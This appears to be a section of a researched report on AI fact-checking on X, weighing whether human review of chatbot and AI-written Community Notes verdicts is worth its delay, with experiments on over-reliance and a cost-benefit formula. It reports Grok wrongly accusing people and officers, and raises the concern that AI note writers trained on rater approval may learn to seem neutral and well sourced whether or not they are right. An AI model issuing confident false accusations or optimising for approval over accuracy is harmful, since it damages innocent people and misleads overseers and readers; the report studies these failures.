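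Verdicts can attach to the account as well as the post. Until December 2024, Instagram displayed a pop-up when someone tried to tag or mention an account that fact-checkers had repeatedly rated. Meta does at least tell users when a fact-checker has rated their content, and it lets them appeal.

Grok's replies don't cause X to hide a post, but a displayed Community Note does reduce the post's reach. CJR cites a study in which posts with a visible note drew fewer reposts and likes, and one of the researchers said that notes had a larger effect when they appeared earlier. A mistaken note would presumably reduce the reach of a true post in the same way.

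Grok's verdicts become final mostly because no other check appears. Of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren analysed, 84.4% never received a Community Note, and only 3.3% had one on display. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Notes that do appear come late. In Bobek and colleagues' data from 2025, the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, and in 85.7% of those cases somebody had already asked Grok.

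Chatbots may also be drawing people away from the slower system. The news site Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that compared activity in the three months after Grok's arrival on X with a projection from the three months before. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short baseline, and the programme may have been losing volunteers for other reasons.

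### What a correction can restore

The political scientist Emily Thorson coined the term "belief echo" for the effect that a false claim still has on people's attitudes after they stop believing it. In three experiments, published as *Belief Echoes* in 2016, participants read a damaging claim about a politician, and some then read a correction. Those who read the correction no longer believed the claim, but they still thought less of the politician than people who had never read the claim, even when the correction came immediately.

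Thorson proposed two explanations. The bad feeling may remain after the reason for it has gone, or readers may infer that a politician who attracts one accusation has probably done something else to deserve it. Either could apply to Anna Berg. A reader who learns that Grok was wrong about her electricity figure may keep a vague sense that she is careless with numbers.

The experiments did not involve automated fact-checkers, and an accusation about a politician's conduct may leave a stronger impression than a wrong verdict on a statistic. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025) cites two studies in which labelling a text as misinformation also reduced trust in unrelated information. Withdrawing the label might not restore that trust.

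Some evidence also suggests that corrections could do a lot of good. In He and colleagues' experiment, a correct "true" verdict raised trust in a true headline by about a point, roughly as much as a wrong "false" verdict lowered it. The two might cancel out if one followed the other, but the experiment did not test that sequence, and the belief echo experiments suggest that the speaker would not fully recover. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by nearly 16 points. Wack and Warren cite other studies in which confirming accurate content strengthened belief in it, and a four-country study in which people were more willing to engage with confirmations than with refutations.

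Persuasion by a chatbot can last, too. Rand, a co-author of the Grok study, reports that brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect persisted two months later. This suggests that chatbots could help correct mistakes, but the same team has found that language models can also convince people of conspiracy theories, so a chatbot's false accusation may be persuasive as well.

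The larger obstacle is getting the correction to the people who saw the mistake. Let *s* be the share of those people who see the correction, and *e* the share of the lost trust that it restores in someone who sees it. The share of the damage that remains is then

1 − *s* × *e*.

Suppose a correction restores 80% of the lost trust among people who see it, but it reaches only half of those who saw the original verdict. Then 60% of the damage remains. If it reaches only a tenth of them, 92% remains, and even a correction that fully restored trust among those it reached would leave 90%.

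For a chatbot's verdict on X, *s* is probably low. When Grok gives a different verdict, it appears under a new question, and people who read the old one have little reason to come back. People who saw the claim in a screenshot are even less likely to see the new answer. Cruz's deletion removed the accusation but didn't inform readers that it had been wrong, and Downing's audience on Facebook would have had to learn about the error elsewhere. X could do better, since it plans to message users about posts that receive a Community Note. But under the present rules, a note that clears the speaker can't be displayed, so the messages would spread accusations but not retractions.

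A correction also doesn't undo what people have already done. By the time Grok posted that it had named the wrong officers, police had moved Christi Hill out of her home.

### Small audiences and sceptical readers

Most wrong verdicts will never cause trouble on this scale. The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and Bobek and colleagues concluded that the main reader is usually the person who asked. Nearly 80% of the requests were replies within existing threads, where casual readers seldom look. The data are from the first months after Grok joined X, when many people were trying it out, but nothing suggests that the typical reply now has a mass audience.

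However, the median doesn't describe the few replies that spread, and view counts leave out screenshots. The draft about MSNBC officially had no public audience. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 wrong accusations, of which 990 get 44 views each and ten get 100,000 each. The ten account for 96% of the views. Accusations about war photographs, like those from Gaza, and protest videos tend to be the kind that spread this widely.

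Readers can also disbelieve a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short message saying that ChatGPT was politically biased against them made it less persuasive. Grok already has a political reputation, which may be why responses to it split by party in Renault and colleagues' experiment.

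Scepticism protects people less than one might hope. He and colleagues found that participants' sense of the chatbot's politics hardly affected how much it influenced them, except on true headlines that were unwelcome to their side. They also cite research by Martel and Rand in which people who distrusted fact-checkers still responded to fact-checks. An experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) found that fact-checks worked on Republicans, who are often thought to be suspicious of them, and worked especially well when they came from AI.

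It also matters who the sceptics are, because the danger comes from readers who dislike the speaker and trust the chatbot, or at least find it useful. Distrust among other readers lowers the average effect of a verdict but does little to stop these readers from accusing the speaker. For example, a supporter of Aymeric Caron who thinks Grok is worthless will ignore a verdict against him, but would not have accused him anyway.

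Speakers can answer back, and for a prominent speaker this may be enough to repair the harm. Journalists investigated on behalf of Caron, Newsom and MSNBC within days, and in the MSNBC case there was plenty of other footage to compare. A person with 200 followers who posts a true story about a local school has no press office, and no fact-checking organisation is likely to take up the case. Fewer people will read the wrong verdict, but they may include the speaker's neighbours and employer.

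### A narrower version of the premise

There is good evidence that readers believe wrong verdicts. Two experiments with very different models measured a loss of trust in true headlines, and the one with the better model found no sign that readers had learned to spot its errors. The evidence that readers act on these verdicts relies more on individual cases. DeVerna and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's answers changed what people were willing to share, but found no significant change for the true headlines it had wrongly called false. Much of what is known about labels comes from Meta's own figures.

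A prompt correction in the same thread, seen by the same 44 people, could repair nearly all the damage, so "The damage outlasts any correction" is too strong. A more defensible premise is that readers tend to believe a wrong verdict, and that a correction usually repairs only part of the damage when the verdict accuses a recognisable person and spreads beyond the original thread.

The inequality for prior approval should therefore not use a single average for *h*, the harm that a later correction could not repair. This harm is close to zero for most wrong verdicts and very large for a few, so an average would make review look either slightly worthwhile or slightly wasteful in every case. Review is probably a waste of time for the typical reply, but well worth a delay for a verdict that thousands of strangers are about to repeat.

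## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Holding back a verdict for review helps only if the reviewer notices when it is wrong. Premise 3 of the argument for human review is that reviewers catch a useful share of the errors. This share is the factor *c* in the inequality for prior approval. In two fact-checking experiments, ordinary people disagreed with 35% to 64% of a machine's wrong verdicts, depending partly on what the researchers showed them.

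### Who reviews, and when

Prior approval by a trained checker, as in Duke's Gardener tool, is the only form of review that can stop a wrong verdict before any reader sees it. In crowd rating, as on Community Notes, volunteers vote on whether the public sees a draft, but one of the many volunteers can leak it first, as happened with the note about MSNBC's protest footage.

A company can also spot-check verdicts by having a reviewer examine a sample, usually after publication. Suppose software has issued 500 "false" verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 25 of the 500. The sample will contain two or three wrong ones, so about 47 of the 50 people wrongly accused get no help. Spot checks are still useful because they reveal the error rate, and a company that learns that one verdict in ten is wrong can repair the software or switch it off.

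An appeal begins when somebody complains about a published verdict. That person can give the reviewer evidence that the software may have lacked. Anna Berg, for example, can send the report where she found her electricity figure. However, she has to find out about the verdict first, and by then other people have read it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a company employs someone to approve verdicts before publication. The reviewer gets through 300 an hour and reads only the machine's explanation of each one. The company can truthfully say that a person approves every verdict, but that person hardly checks them.

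A reviewer needs the authority to overturn a verdict, enough time to examine it, access to evidence other than the machine's account, and the skill to judge that evidence. The reviewer in the example may have the authority and skill but has only 12 seconds per verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people who checked sentences using their own online research managed about 25 an hour, and a quarter of their answers were still wrong.

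A reviewer without independent evidence can catch an error only if the explanation contradicts itself or the reviewer already knows the truth about the claim. Such a reviewer would miss the error in a fluent explanation that cites the wrong year's statistics.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more general account. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only with four things:

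- *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what to do about it;
- *self-control*, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that the person wants to prevent the harm.

Authority is a kind of causal power, while evidence and skill both contribute to epistemic access. The other two conditions concern the reviewer's attention and intentions. If the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, oversight won't be effective, even with plenty of time. And a reviewer who dislikes Berg may approve a doubtful verdict against her. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that interface designers can't stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Community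 Notes deals with hostile raters by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree.

Most of the professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) said that the final verdict was not one person's responsibility. Some struggled to explain how they reached it, and one mentioned "instinct". A single employee approving a queue of machine verdicts is therefore a weaker check than a newsroom's editorial process, even if that employee used to work in a newsroom.

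### Careful and deferential reviewers

A reviewer can err by letting a wrong verdict through or by blocking a right one. The table shows how two invented reviewers would handle the same 500 "false" verdicts, of which 50 are wrong. The careful reviewer overturns 80% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones. The deferential reviewer overturns 20% of the wrong verdicts and 2% of the right ones.

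| | No review | Careful reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts stopped | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Right verdicts blocked | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| Verdicts published | 500 | 415 | 481 |
| Wrong ones among them | 50 (10%) | 10 (2.4%) | 40 (8.3%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 90% | 89% | 90.2% |

The careful reviewer prevents four times as many wrong accusations as the deferential reviewer but makes slightly fewer correct decisions overall. Right verdicts outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so blocking even a tenth of the right ones results in 45 incorrect decisions. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to blocking a right verdict and allowing a false accusation, so anyone who thinks the false accusation is worse should prefer the careful reviewer.

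A high catch rate is not enough, though, if the reviewer also blocks many right verdicts. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would stop half of the wrong verdicts but also half of the right ones, so 10% of the published verdicts would still be wrong. Even careful review looks much less attractive when the software is more accurate. If only five of the 500 verdicts were wrong, the careful reviewer would stop four of them but also block about 50 right ones.

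### Experiments on over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer when one's own check would have shown it was wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asking 80 crowdworkers to each judge 20 claims as true or false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people. Each of five groups of 16 participants saw different help. The table shows how often each group judged correctly when ChatGPT was right about the claim and when it was wrong.

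| What participants saw | ChatGPT was right | ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they apparently didn't notice which ones needed more thought. Many said that an explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

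The third row can also describe a reviewer. People who saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation rejected 35% of its wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones. A reviewer who did the same with the 500 "false" verdicts would stop about 18 of the 50 wrong ones and nearly 60 right ones, and 7.7% of the published verdicts would be wrong. That error rate is barely lower than the deferential reviewer's, and this reviewer would block six times as many right verdicts. Overall, people who saw the explanation were right on 74% of the claims, while ChatGPT alone was right on 78%.

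Giving reviewers independent evidence improved their judgement where the machine was wrong, but it took longer. Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation, so a company that pays reviewers by the hour will be tempted to give them only the explanation.

The groups were small, and the model, GPT-3.5, is obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their explanations probably contain fewer contradictions too, which would remove the clue people used most.

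Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran larger experiments with a better checking model. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and paid participants to rate whether each was accurate. The checking model searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a rating with a confidence score. It was right 87.7% of the time, while individual participants working without it were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below the 71.3% the participants reached by majority vote.

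The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of the model's output. On the low-confidence sentences, people's accuracy improved significantly only when they saw the search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or rating. These participants were right more often than unaided ones where the model was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3%) and did no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Participants who saw the rating together with either the reasoning or the confidence score did significantly worse than unaided ones on sentences the model got wrong.

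This suggests hiding the machine's verdict until the reviewer has reached a conclusion from the evidence. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied on the machine's advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. Using several reviewers also helps. In a follow-up experiment with the evidence-only version, individuals were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences and the majority vote was right on 84.5%.

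The best design may change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round, the same pool of participants had become much better at the task, and individuals were right 82.7% of the time without help. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing participants the model's full output, with its rating and confidence, made them less accurate on the hard sentences.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were similarly willing to follow the model, but that this did less harm. Participants who saw a model's two most likely answers to a question adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. But on the questions the model got wrong, they were no less accurate than unaided participants. These questions were hard, and people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9%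 of the time. A reviewer of verdicts has an easier job in one respect, because they can block a doubtful accusation without knowing the truth.

### Would professionals do better?

Si and Jain both recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Professional fact-checkers should catch more errors than these participants because they know where to find official statistics and how to trace a photograph. They also have more reason to care about a mistake. But they may still be wrong when they overrule the software.

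*NewsBench* (2026), a test of how accurately AI systems report the news, provides some evidence that human experts can miss errors that an AI catches. It compared an AI judge's ratings of factual claims with those of human experts. The AI judge was much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false, so a human reviewer could be useful for checking its "false" verdicts. But when fact-checkers re-examined more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true, they found that in 60% of them either the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

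If those experts had reviewed the AI's verdicts before publication, many of the verdicts they overturned would not have been clear errors. In the other 40%, they would have prevented a false alarm. The experts also agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two qualified reviewers could therefore reach different decisions about the same accusation.

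Ambiguity may still be a good reason to withhold a public "false". The speaker who said "all restrictions" got a detail wrong, and readers who saw only the one-word verdict might have imagined something worse. A reviewer can replace the verdict with a sentence saying which restrictions remain. The experiments, which score answers as right or wrong, do not measure this benefit.

### When people make the machine worse

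*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the machine's input, as in most human review.

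The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The paper cites examples of both from another study. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

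Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the individual figures may be wrong. But such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

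If the software is already better than the available reviewers, these results are weaker evidence against premise 3 than they seem, because nearly all of them measure overall performance. By that measure, the careful reviewer in the invented example also makes the system worse, despite preventing 40 of the 50 wrong accusations. Testing premise 3 requires separate counts of the wrong accusations stopped and the right verdicts blocked, which an average over many kinds of tasks can't provide.

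Researchers also dispute whether the experiments gave people a fair chance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

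None of those studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Still, a reviewer who never learns which approvals were mistakes probably can't tell when the software is untrustworthy. A company could tell its reviewers the outcome of appeals and of later, more thorough checks. For breaking news, that feedback might take days to arrive, and some claims are never settled.

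### What volunteers do with AI-written notes

Community Notes has tested human review of machine-written corrections on a larger scale than any laboratory could. In R Street Institute's data, raters reached a decision on 6,391 AI-written notes and found 88.8% of them helpful, compared with 68.5% for notes written by people. The AI notes did better in every subject the study compared.

When the study period ended in March 2026, 71.5% of the AI notes and 79.5% of the human notes were still waiting for a decision. Some had too few ratings. The algorithm held back others that had enough ratings because most came from one side of the political divide. R Street estimates that 7,040 AI notes only needed more raters, and that about 6,200 of these would have succeeded if they had got them.

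That estimate assumes the unrated notes were as good as the rated ones, but nobody knows whether they were. The 88.8% may also make the software look better than it is, because X's own AI writer sometimes deletes a poorly rated draft after only three ratings, and a deleted draft can't receive a final "not helpful" decision. Miller and colleagues describe this practice as of June 2026, so it is unclear how much it affected the earlier data.

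The backlog protects speakers crudely, since a note that nobody rates stays off the post. Correct notes are as likely as mistaken ones to be held back for lack of raters. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any. This filter is far stricter than the careful reviewer, who blocks a tenth of the right verdicts, and much of its strictness has nothing to do with whether the note is true.

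In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer to study raters' reactions more closely. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. More of the human notes ended up on display (18.0%, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes), but the human notes had usually appeared earlier and collected more ratings. Among politically moderate raters, the AI notes scored about ten percentage points higher, and this advantage shrank towards both political extremes. When Li and Bakker counted only the raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher.

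Besides approving or rejecting a draft, raters can improve it. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the system then decides whether to rewrite it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Later versions were more helpful than the first, and suggestions that challenged the main claim were among those linked to the largest improvements, so volunteers do notice substantive problems.

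Human reviewers have limited authority because the software chooses which of their suggestions to adopt. It adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable, so adopting them all would not have been an improvement either. Few people took part, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second. Of the collaborative notes, 1.8% earned "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period.

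### Helpful is not the same as accurate

A "helpful" rating means a reader thought a note was worth showing. Raters can give reasons such as good sources, clear writing or neutral language, and accuracy is only part of what they consider. They reject even a true note if the post was a joke that needed no correction, and raters on both sides can approve a false note if they believe it.

Suppose Berg writes, correctly, that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017. An AI writer drafts a polite note saying the real figure was 2%, with a link to an official report. The report is genuine, but its 2% figure is for all energy, not just electricity. Raters from the left and the right find the note clear and well sourced, few of them open the link, and the note appears under Berg's post. Requiring raters from both sides to agree helps protect her from partisan ratings, but it can't catch a mistake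 that both sides make.

In Li and Bakker's data, raters who were not fully satisfied with a note marked it "incorrect" about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human ones (22.6%). They were less likely to call the AI notes biased or to complain about missing or unreliable sources, and more likely to say that the note wasn't needed. AI notes drew fewer unfavourable ratings, so raters may have called fewer of them incorrect overall. But much of the AI notes' advantage seems to come from tone and sourcing, and a note can be neutral and well sourced but still wrong.

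Helpfulness and accuracy go together to some extent. Medical professionals who examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines found almost all of them accurate. Miller and colleagues put the figure at 97% and *Needs More Ratings* puts it at 98%, apparently for the same study. Other research found that notes and professional fact-checkers agree far more often than they disagree. The vaccine study appeared in 2024, before AI note writers existed, and it covered a subject on which good sources are easy to find.

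Raters' approval could become a weaker sign of accuracy as X trains its own AI writer on what raters like. This training would make the notes more accurate if raters reliably spotted errors, but if they mostly reward a neutral tone and a respectable link, the software would learn to produce those whether or not the note is right. The studies by R Street and by Li and Bakker both measured raters' opinions, so they can't show which is happening. To find out, independent fact-checkers would have to judge a random sample of the notes that raters approved.

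Such a check is becoming more important because a few programs now write many of the notes. Indicator found that eight AI accounts produced 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A program can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of notes, while a human volunteer's blind spot affects only a handful. Spot checks would also be efficient, since a sample of a few hundred notes from those eight accounts would represent half of what the public sees.

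### Green's objection

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than not requiring it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world that call for a person to supervise software used in public decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies are based on the assumption that people can do this, but most of the research he reviewed suggests that they can't do it reliably.

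The requirement then makes matters worse, because it gives governments a reason to adopt software they should have rejected. Everyone feels safer, but the underlying faults remain, and when something goes wrong, the junior employee who approved the decision gets the blame. Green wrote about governments but says that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. For example, if the reviewer who approves 300 verdicts an hour passes one that ruins somebody's reputation, the company can blame the reviewer, who never had a realistic chance of catching the error.

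Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They cite cases in which human operators caught errors by automated systems, and research on what helps people catch them. In one approach, the software narrows the possible answers to a small set that very probably contains the right one, and if more than one answer remains, a person chooses among them. People decided more accurately this way on certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues see the mixed results as a reason to specify when oversight works, and they try to do so with their four conditions.

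Berger and colleagues' reanalysis supports this reply, since the typical experiment left out things that help people learn. So does the evidence-only display in Jain and colleagues' study, at least for reviewers who are new to the task. But these replies show only that review can work in favourable conditions. Green's complaint is about what organisations will provide once a rule requires human involvement. Favourable conditions are expensive, and a company can comply more cheaply by hiring the 300-an-hour reviewer.

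Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the software at all, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the software until the justification was approved.

A company that publishes verdicts about people could face the same demand for evidence. It could secretly add verdicts it knows to be right or wrong to the reviewers' queue, and publish the share of each that the reviewers overturn. It could tell reviewers the answers afterwards, giving them the feedback most experiments left out. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as a misdated photograph with a persuasive explanation, or the test would be too easy. If reviewers caught only a fifth of the planted errors, the company could no longer present human approval as a safeguard.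 It would have to give reviewers more time and better evidence, or stop publishing the verdicts.

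## Whether human review is worth the delay, and which verdicts need it

While a reviewer checks the verdict on a post, the post stays online without an answer. Premise 4 of the argument for human review is that catching errors does more good than this delay does harm. The premise looks weakest when the post is false and already hurting someone.

### The case for publishing at once

Strangers abused Michael Mallinson because they believed a rumour that he had killed Charlie Kirk. A correct verdict of "false" would have helped him most in the first few minutes, before the rumour spread. Nakov and colleagues cite research finding that over half of the spread of some viral claims happened within ten minutes of posting.

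In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X from the spring of 2023 for which somebody had proposed a Community Note. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Notes reduced later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect on retweets or likes, possibly because the notes came too late.

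Grok typically replies in about a minute, whereas the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok about the same post, according to Wack and Warren. That median covers only the 968 posts that ended up with a displayed note. Most of the posts that people asked Grok about never received a note, so waiting for one would usually have produced no verdict.

Fast verdicts can also help honest people. When Grok gave a plain verdict, it judged about half of the posts true, and a "true" verdict can clear someone whom other users doubt. Honest people may often need this help, since a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, cited by Wack and Warren, found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so if it held all of Grok's verdicts for review, someone under suspicion would have to wait for the only public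 confirmation available there.

A chatbot can also bring professional fact-checkers' work to people who would not have looked for it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok missed some manipulated material but at other times answered correctly and cited professional organisations such as the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh.

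However, the comparison with Community Notes exaggerates the drawbacks of prior approval. Notes take hours because volunteers who usually disagree must find the same note helpful, whereas a paid reviewer could decide within minutes. A displayed note also appears under the post for every reader, while few people see the typical Grok reply. Grok's quick answer therefore seldom reaches the people spreading the falsehood. A fast answer is also more likely to be wrong when the event is only an hour old.

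### What fact-checkers do before they publish

Professional fact-checkers accept the delay because they could lose their readers' trust over a wrong verdict. Nakov and colleagues write that fact-checkers publish only "after meticulous research", and that fully automated methods "will inevitably be imperfect".

Full Fact and the Croatian organisation Faktograf both require people to review work produced with AI. According to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*, people write all of its fact-checks, and at least two senior colleagues review each one. At least one person reviews anything staff produce with AI's help. At Faktograf (2025), the person who used the AI tool must review the output, and an editor must also verify it if it is journalism.

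The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession, surveyed its signatories in February 2026 and heard from 141 organisations in 71 countries. Its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) found that 53.3% had built AI tools into their work and 5.1% used none, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research (77.4%), while 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% the year before.

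*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers in 2025. Many wanted AI to help draft Community Notes and find earlier fact-checks, but not to publish notes without human oversight. One said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". The interviewees have a stake in keeping human review, because automated and volunteer systems threaten their authority and future relevance.

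Human fact-checkers can point to specific steps that a chatbot skips. Under *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network's signatories try to contact whoever made a claim and ask for supporting evidence. They set out the relevant evidence on both sides and normally check each key element against more than one named source. When they correct a mistake, they try to make sure that people who saw the original also see the correction.

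Grok doesn't contact the speaker whose claim it is checking. A message to Aymeric Caron or to the news agency AFP could have established who had photographed Mariam Dawwas, and when. To limit delay, the code lets signatories go ahead if the speaker doesn't reply in time, and it doesn't require them to make contact if that would be unsafe.

Outside breaking news, a delay for human checks may do almost no harm. When West Midlands Police prepared a report about excluding football fans from a match with Aston Villa in November 2025, they relied on an AI tool that supplied false information. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* called it "puzzling" that the force had not made a few calls instead.

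The network has no rule about AI in its code. Its director, Angie Holan, said in June 2025 that AI assistants "can either fabricate results or give biased answers" after people change the assistants' instructions (Taipei Times, 2025). A reviewer employed by the company that changed the instructions may find it hard to object.

Slow human checks also improve chatbots' answers. Full Fact repeated its questions to the chatbots after publishing its articles. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window for a real one now answered correctly, although some other errors remained. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims. Chatbots will have fewer checks to draw on if the fact-checking profession shrinks. Thirty fact-checking outlets closed in 2025 and only ten opened,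 and 437 were active by mid-2026, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026).

### When reviewing one verdict pays

The inequality for prior approval used averages, but a platform has to decide about individual verdicts. If *q*, the chance that a particular verdict is wrong, replaces the wrong-accusation share, review pays if

*q* × *c* × *h* > *d*.

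The table shows how many times larger than *d*, the cost of delay and labour, the harm *h* must be.

| Share of errors caught | 20% chance of error | 10% chance of error | 2% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 35% | 14 | 29 | 143 |

The careful reviewer in the earlier invented example caught 80% of the errors, while the lowest figure in the fact-checking experiments was 35%. As a rough guess, 10 to 20% of Grok's "false" verdicts in early 2026 were wrong. If better software brought that rate down to 2%, review would be worth the delay for far fewer verdicts.

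The chance of error also depends on the speaker. In an earlier example, 68% of the "false" verdicts against the mostly truthful Anna Berg were wrong. For those verdicts, careful review would be worthwhile even if the harm from a wrong verdict were only about twice the cost of the review. But reviewing verdicts more carefully for speakers with good records would mean treating the same claim differently depending on who made it, which the network's code forbids its signatories to do.

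The cost of labour is a weak objection to quick human checks. If a reviewer earns $25 an hour and handles 25 verdicts an hour, each review costs a dollar. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those, and the delay itself does no harm, review would pay whenever a wrong verdict did more than $12.50 worth of harm. By the earlier estimate, Grok gave roughly 2,100 public "false" verdicts a day in early 2026. Eleven people working eight-hour shifts could review them all, and X could presumably afford to employ them.

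A professional may spend a full day checking a claim, and reviewing every verdict that thoroughly would take 2,100 people every day. In the network's survey of fact-checking organisations, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff in 2025.

Volunteers can't easily fill the gap. Indicator found that only 29% of the people who began writing Community Notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. AI note writers add to the volunteers' work, because AI can write notes but only people can rate them.

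So far, *d* has covered only delay and labour. Reviewers also overturn some correct verdicts, and then a false statement may stay unanswered for good. Let *o* be the share of correct verdicts that they overturn and *m* the harm each of these mistakes does. Review then pays if

*q* × *c* × *h* > *d* + (1 − *q*) × *o* × *m*.

The careful reviewer overturned 10% of correct verdicts. If a verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected gain from review is 0.08*h*, where *h* is the harm done by a wrong accusation, and the expected loss from overturned correct verdicts is 0.09*m*, where *m* is the harm done by an unanswered falsehood. Even leaving aside delay and labour, review would be worthwhile only if a wrong accusation did more harm than an unanswered falsehood. If the chance of error is 2%, a wrong accusation would have to do more than six times as much harm.

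The rule also leaves out who suffers the harm. A delay may slightly inconvenience thousands of readers, while one person may lose a job because of a wrong verdict. Someone who objects to risking one person's livelihood for other people's convenience could support review even where publishing at once would do less harm in total.

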